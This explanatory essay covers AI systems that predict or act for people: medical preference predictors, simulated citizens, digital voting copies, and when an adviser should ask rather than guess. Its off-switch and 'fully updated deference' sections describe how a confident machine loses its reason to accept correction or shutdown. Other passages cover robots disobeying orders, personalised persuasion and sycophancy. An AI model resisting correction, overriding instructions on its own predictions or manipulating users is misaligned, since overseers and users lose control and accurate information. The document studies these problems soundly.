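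People also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Suppose a patient always refused injections because she was terrified of needles, although she very much wanted to live. If her doctors applied substituted judgement literally, they would withhold a life-saving drip. Earp and colleagues think a predictor should instead identify the treatment that fits her deeper values. That is probably the right aim, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers can compare a predicted choice with what a healthy person says she would choose. To test a prediction about her deeper values, they must first decide which of her choices were mistakes, and they cannot tell that from her behaviour alone.

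Doctors may never learn that a prediction was wrong. A patient who dies after they withhold treatment can't correct them, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. It is therefore best to correct a predictor before anyone needs it. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want, for the person to edit and approve while she still can. The final document would then contain her own decisions, although the draft could influence them, since some participants in Singapore gave up their first answer when they saw a different one.

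### Simulated citizens

The people whose views matter to a government can usually speak for themselves, but asking them takes time and money, and those who respond to a public consultation may not be typical. In June 2026 the Canadian government published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which promises free AI training for everyone. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) simulated how people with different skills might react to 20 of its policies.

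Researchers created 3,200 simulated adults from the records of real Canadians in an international survey of adult skills. GPT-5-mini received a description of each person's education, work, health and use of technology, and rated policies from that person's point of view. Its ratings fell in the upper half of the scale 99.5% of the time for support, but only 56.4% of the time for direct personal benefit. For the 48 simulated people who had never used a digital device, the figures were 90.4% and 12.3%.

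The researchers did not compare any of these ratings with real people's answers. The descriptions stated that someone had never used a device, so the low expectations may reflect only what GPT-5-mini assumes about such people. The near-unanimous support also looks suspicious, because in discussions between simulated people who had rated a policy very differently, the second speaker began by explicitly agreeing with the first 91.6% of the time. If the model overstates support by 20 points, simulating three million citizens instead of 3,200 would not correct the error, because the same model produces every answer.

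The simulation did raise practical questions that a government could investigate. In one simulated conversation, for example, the speakers said that people paid to attend training might lose some of their social assistance. A city could similarly use simulated residents to look for problems with a flood barrier, such as a blocked footpath to a clinic, and then ask the people who use the path. But it couldn't cite the simulated residents as evidence that most real residents approve. Das and colleagues likewise say their method cannot replace consulting the people affected.

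Critics of the Canadian strategy objected that the government had introduced it without public debate. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of what the public would have said wouldn't answer that objection. People also learn from a debate, and may change their minds or propose options that weren't already being considered. And if a simulation misrepresents a group, its members may never find out that it was used in their place, so nobody with first-hand knowledge will correct it.

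### Copies that speak, negotiate or vote

Some proposals would have an AI system act for one person. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving each citizen a software agent that predicts how they would vote on every bill. On the Habermolt website, agents already write opinions and rank statements for absent users. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) describes a more limited "delegate", a temporary, partial copy of someone that carries out one task and leaves a short record of what it did.

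Brunet argues that a good copy should reproduce the range of responses a person might give, since the person would not always respond the same way. This may be a good standard for a conversation, but it is a poor one for a vote. If the official is undecided, a copy that varied its answers as she does would match her vote less often than one that always gave her more likely answer. With another week, she might read the survey and make up her mind, which neither copy would do.

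Brunet also conjectures that copies will tend to diverge from people over long periods because they have less to lose. Someone who breaks a promise has to live with the consequences, but a copy may act less cautiously because its owner can reset it. Nobody has tested this. If it is right, a copy would be least reliable in long negotiations, where each side needs to know that the other will keep its word.

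Accuracy alone would not entitle a copy to act for the official. The council does not treat her vote as a measurement of her opinion. If it did, her husband could vote for her whenever he was sure of her views. Consent and contracts work similarly, since a seller can't hold her to an agreement merely because she would have signed it. She could authorize a copy in advance, as people do with lawyers, but its authority would then come from her permission and cover only what she had permitted.

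How easily the official can correct a copy's mistake depends on what the copy does. If it misstates her view at a public meeting, she can issue a correction the next day. A signed contract is harder to undo, and a council may not reopen a vote. So a copy that negotiates or votes would need her approval before its action took effect, which removes much of the convenience. Approval is also a weak check if people give it without much thought. Few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written, and the participants in Singapore accepted nine of the 19 recommendations that contradicted their own choices. So someone who wants the official's own view should ask for it before showing her the copy's version.

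If the official had expected to be away, she could have left a written instruction, such as "Vote no unless the national government pays for the barrier." If the council's rules allowed it, a colleague could follow the instruction without predicting anything. Like an advance directive, though, it might not cover what happened. If the engineers revised their estimate the night before the vote, the colleague would have to guess how she would have responded to the new estimate or leave her vote uncast.

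## How much should an adviser rely on its model?

An AI adviser can usually ask an official what she wants, while a colleague voting in her absence may have to guess. But questions take time, and an adviser that asked about everything would be little use to someone with only a few minutes to spare.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the official asks for a recheck, and the adviser infers a 0.75 probability that she doubts the flood risk and a 0.25 probability that she minds the cost. Advice that fits her true reason is worth 10 points to her. Advice that fits the wrong reason is worth −10, because it wastes her time and she may stop trusting the adviser. Asking for her reason subtracts 1 point.

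If the adviser guesses that she doubts the risk, it can expect

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5

If it asks and she answers truly, it can expect 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. With a probability of p instead of 0.75, guessing is worth 20p − 10, which reaches 9 when p is 0.95. Asking is therefore better below 0.95, and guessing is better above it. More generally, if her answer will be true, the adviser should ask whenever

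(1 − p) × (value of right advice − value of wrong advice) > cost of asking

Under this rule, the adviser should guess if the official is about to walk into the meeting and a question would lose her 6 points, because asking is then worth only 4. It can also guess more freely when mistakes are easy to fix. If she can reject the wrong document and get the right one a few minutes later, so that a wrong guess is still worth 4 points, the adviser only needs to be about 83% sure before guessing.

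Her answer may not be true, since people sometimes sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Suppose she names her true reason 90% of the time, whichever it is. An adviser that starts out 75% sure of her reason should then follow her answer. It will be right 90% of the time and score 8 points on average, or 7 after subtracting the point for asking. Asking is still better than guessing, but only if the adviser starts out less than 85% sure.

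| Probability that the adviser's guess is right | Value of guessing | Value of asking if she always answers truly | Value of asking if she answers truly 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9 | 8.8 |

In the last two rows, an answer that is right only 90% of the time can't change what the adviser should do, so the effort of asking would be wasted. If the adviser is 95% sure that she doubts the risk and she says she minds the cost, it is still more likely than not that she doubts the risk.

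An indirect question may be worth less than a direct one. Asking about a national grant raises the chance of choosing the right document to only about 83%. After the deduction for asking, the question is worth 5.5 points, barely more than guessing.

The calculation also shows why calibration matters as well as accuracy. Suppose two advisers both guess right 75% of the time. The first puts its confidence at 0.75, so it asks, and gets 9 points if the official answers truthfully. The second puts its confidence at 0.97, so it expects 9.4 points from guessing and doesn't ask. Guessing actually gets it 5 points on average, so its overconfidence leaves the official 4 points worse off.

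Underconfidence does less harm here. An adviser that is right 99% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 75% will ask when it should guess, and lose 0.8 points. An unnecessary question loses at most the points deducted for asking, whereas a bad guess can lose up to 20. For decisions like this one, an adviser that is unsure of its calibration should lean towards asking.

### Assistance games and the off switch

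In 2016 four computer scientists at Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, built a similar idea into a machine's goals, in what researchers now call an assistance game. The players are a person and a machine, and both receive the same reward, based on the person's reward function, which only she knows. The machine can do well only by finding out what she wants, so it has a reason to watch her, ask her questions and accept corrections. She also has a reason to teach it, even if that means doing a task less efficiently herself.

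The same four researchers applied this to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*, published in 2017. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she knows what she wants and chooses rationally, she will allow the action only when U is above zero. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero:

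E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The right-hand side is the best it can do without her. The two sides are equal if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. If it thinks both are possible, waiting is better.

Suppose the flood adviser can order a new river survey in the official's name. The order is worth 10 if she wants one and −10 if she doesn't, and the adviser is 75% sure that she does. Ordering the survey at once is worth 5 on average. Preparing the order and leaving it for her to approve is worth 0.75 × 10, or 7.5, on average, because she will reject it if she doesn't want it.

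This gives the adviser a reason to defer even without a rule requiring it, but that reason weakens as the adviser becomes more confident. If she always decides correctly, asking for approval is worth 10p, and its advantage over acting at once shrinks from 2.5 points when p is 0.75 to 0.1 points when p is 0.99. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worth 10p − 1, so an adviser that is more than 90% sure expects to do better by ordering the survey without asking her.

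Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called a version of this "the problem of fully updated deference". A machine that has learned everything it expects to learn from people no longer has this reason to let them correct it. Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine that really has learned what people want will do it anyway. That reply works when the machine's confidence is justified, but people most need an off switch when the machine is confident and wrong.

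### Confident for the wrong reasons

Smitha Milli and three colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, examined this problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They imagined a person who sometimes gives a robot mistaken orders. A robot with a correct model of her can do better than one that obeys every order, because it can infer what she wants from all her orders and disobey the mistaken ones. But its performance can suffer if the model is wrong. In their simulations, a model that left out something she cared about was more harmful than one that included something she didn't. They concluded that robots might sometimes disobey, but should err on the side of obedience.

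More evidence can make such an error worse. Suppose the official opposes the barrier because it would cut a neighbourhood off from the river, but her adviser considers only two explanations, that she doubts the risk or that she minds the cost. She asks for a recheck of the engineers' estimate at three meetings in a row, as she does with every large project. The adviser assumes that each request is three times as likely if she doubts the risk as if she minds the cost. The probability it assigns to her doubting the risk therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.90 and then 0.96. That is above the 0.95 threshold, so it stops asking and sends her flood records.

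The adviser would have done better to reserve some probability for reasons it had not thought of. If it always reserved 6%, it could never be more than 94% sure of either listed reason. It would keep asking at these stakes, but could still guess when a mistake would do less harm. It should also ask an open question, such as "What is your main concern about the barrier?" If it asks her to choose between risk and cost, she may pick whichever is closer to her actual concern, and her answer would seem to confirm the adviser's mistake.

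The result also depends on how many points each outcome scores. If votes for the barrier score points, the rule will favour persuasion, as PUMA's scoring could.

### Imagining a person's view, or asking for it

Experiments on people also favour asking. *Perspective mistaking*, a 2018 paper by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments testing whether people understand someone better when told to imagine that person's point of view. Participants judged, for instance, what someone was feeling from a photograph, whether a smile was genuine, or which activities their spouse would enjoy. Most people expected that taking the other person's perspective would help.

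Eyal and her colleagues found no consistent evidence that imagining another person's perspective helps people judge that person's mind more accurately. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate overall, and sometimes more confident. Participants did rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, people became more accurate when they talked to the other person about the subject, but not when they only imagined that person's perspective. The researchers concluded that people need new information and can't just rearrange what they already know.

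They did not test language models, which may be better at using the information they have. But Gong and colleagues found little benefit from prompting a model to consider its user's point of view. Telling a model to imagine how the official sees the barrier gives it no new facts about her, but asking her a question might.

An adviser often guesses how much the user already knows. An official who writes about "return periods" may be a trained hydrologist, or may have copied the phrase from the engineers' report. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) repeatedly gave GPT-4o the same question and asked how expert the person asking it was. Its estimates were often inconsistent. With some methods it mostly answered "unknown", which was probably the most sensible reply.

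The PASSING system asks users questions before it answers them. It then estimates the user's level on a five-step scale from novice to expert and adapts its answer. The system was developed through practice conversations with simulated users, some of whom refused to answer badly phrased questions. From these conversations, a language model extracted 13 strategies for what to ask and eight for how to ask it.

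PASSING needed an average of only 1.2 questions. With human testers, it identified the right level 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the language model and the set of questions. A rival method that relied on earlier conversations was right 16% to 20% of the time. Testers rated how well the answers suited their level 35% to 40% higher with PASSING, but with simulated users the average improvement was only about 4%.

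The comparison makes PASSING look better than it is. The researchers assigned each tester a level to play, with notes on what such a person would know, and the questions came from school and university exams. The wording of an exam question can't reveal which level a tester is playing, so a method that didn't ask had little chance of doing better than guessing. A real official's own words would reveal more. She might also overstate what she knows, which the testers had no reason to do.

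The way a system asks questions also matters. User satisfaction fell when Cao and Huang removed the strategies for phrasing questions. It also tended to fall without the strategies for choosing them, partly because the system then asked questions that were too hard. Besides taking time, questions can therefore put users off, and an official who feels that her adviser is testing her may stop answering.

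### Does tailored advice improve decisions?

The calculation assumes that advice is better when it fits the person, but a recent experiment shows that closely fitted advice can change someone's decision without being any better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence could support any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking, and ranked the companies again.

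The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to the participant. For half the participants, the AI tied every reply to their circumstances, such as their job, income, household or values. It might connect a company's steady earnings to the participant's wish to own something that lasts. Separately, for half the participants, it matched its writing style to their personality. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

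Of the participants who heard arguments framed around their own lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. The personal framing roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Matching participants' personality had no clear effect. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, but those ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by about the same amount with or without the personal framing.

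Participants noticed the personal framing and reported that the AI had influenced them more. But they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, or rate its answers as better. A company that monitored only these ratings would have missed the effect on users' decisions.

The AI's ranking was no better suited to the people who followed it, because the researchers had chosen it without knowing anything about them. Similarly, if the flood adviser knew that the official's daughter attended a city school, it could mention her in an argument for or against the barrier. Personal details can make an argument vivid without making it relevant, which also makes them useful for manipulation. It is safer for an adviser to use its model to choose which evidence the official needs than to make its existing conclusion more appealing.

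Ratings can mislead in the other direction too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody.

Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic, affirming what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that advice had no effect was only weak to moderate, so it may have had a small effect.

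When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it gave the whole £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the participant's point of view. This could be good advice, because the money was the participant's to give, or it could be sycophancy. Adapting to the official's values is part of an adviser's job, but if the adviser moves its flood estimate towards hers, it is withholding information she needs.

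### Combining judgements without a user model

Some decisions may not need a model of the advisee. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this on more than 41,000 recorded judgements from ten datasets. People had decided, for example, whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was fake or whether a defendant would be rearrested. In all ten datasets, the confirmation tree was more accurate than people with AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average.

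The procedure did better because people who received advice mostly kept their first answer. When the AI was right and the person had disagreed with it, the person switched only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tiebreaker did worse when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. But the AI was right more often than not when it disagreed with someone, so the procedure gained more than it lost.

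If everyone's errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

ha + h × [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

where h is the accuracy of each person and a is the accuracy of the AI. The term ha covers the cases where the person and the AI are both right. The bracket covers the cases where only one of them is, and the second person has to pick the right side. For the official and adviser in the earlier example, who are right 70% and 80% of the time, the formula gives 82.6%. That is better than either of them alone, but well short of the 94% she would get if she always knew when to give way.

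The second person also costs money and was needed to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers recombined judgements that people had already made, so they did not see how people would behave if they knew that someone else might settle the matter. The procedure also depends on people being able to judge the question. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people detected barely better than chance.

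The city could use this method for its flood estimate. The official could write down whether she thinks the chance of a severe flood is above 20% before seeing her adviser's answer, and if the two disagree, an engineer from another city could break the tie. The engineer should not have read a summary by the same adviser, or their judgement would not be independent. But the method only suits questions with a right answer. If the official and her adviser disagree about how much the schools matter to her, the adviser should ask her, because a second person's opinion would not settle it.

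### What do Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models?

The companies that make the leading chatbots have published rules on how far their models should infer what users want. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, without reading it too literally or too liberally. It should consider the person's immediate wishes, the goals behind them and standards they may not have mentioned. If someone asks it to fix one bug, it should point out others it notices, because the person probably wants the whole program to work. But it should not assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

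The constitution also lists checking in more than necessary, on simple tasks that Claude carries out for someone, as one of the ways Claude can be annoying. This fits the calculation above, in which a question isn't worth asking when a mistake would do little harm.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. A new part of the Spec deals with the user model. It covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

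According to a Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what a user "really" wants replaces her judgement with its own. The model should still consider how she might respond to information she has overlooked, and raise that information with her where appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz adds that, under the Spec, the model should use what it knows about a user without generalising too far from it or overriding the details of a request.

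The two companies largely agree. Both want a model to look beyond the literal request and leave the decision to the user. OpenAI distinguishes more explicitly between a predicted choice and a real one, while Anthropic is clearer about the drawbacks of unnecessary questions. Anthropic also generally prefers to cultivate good judgement, whereas Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and the same caution applies to any such document.

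Suppose the official asks for a speech against the barrier, and her adviser predicts that she would change her mind if she read the latest river survey. Under either company's rules, the adviser should tell her about the survey and still write the speech if she wants it. It should not quietly write a weak speech because it predicts she will be grateful later. The constitution is specifically against giving someone a watered-down version of what she asked for without telling her.

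Neither company says how confident a model should be before it acts on an inference. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. In a harder case, an official has told her adviser to send her statement to the newspapers at noon. At 11:50, while she is in a meeting and can't be reached, the engineers publish a new estimate. The adviser is 90% sure that she would want to change the statement. If the newspapers will accept it an hour late, the adviser should probably wait and ask her. If they won't, it has to choose between following an instruction she gave without knowing about the estimate and acting on a prediction she has had no chance to correct.
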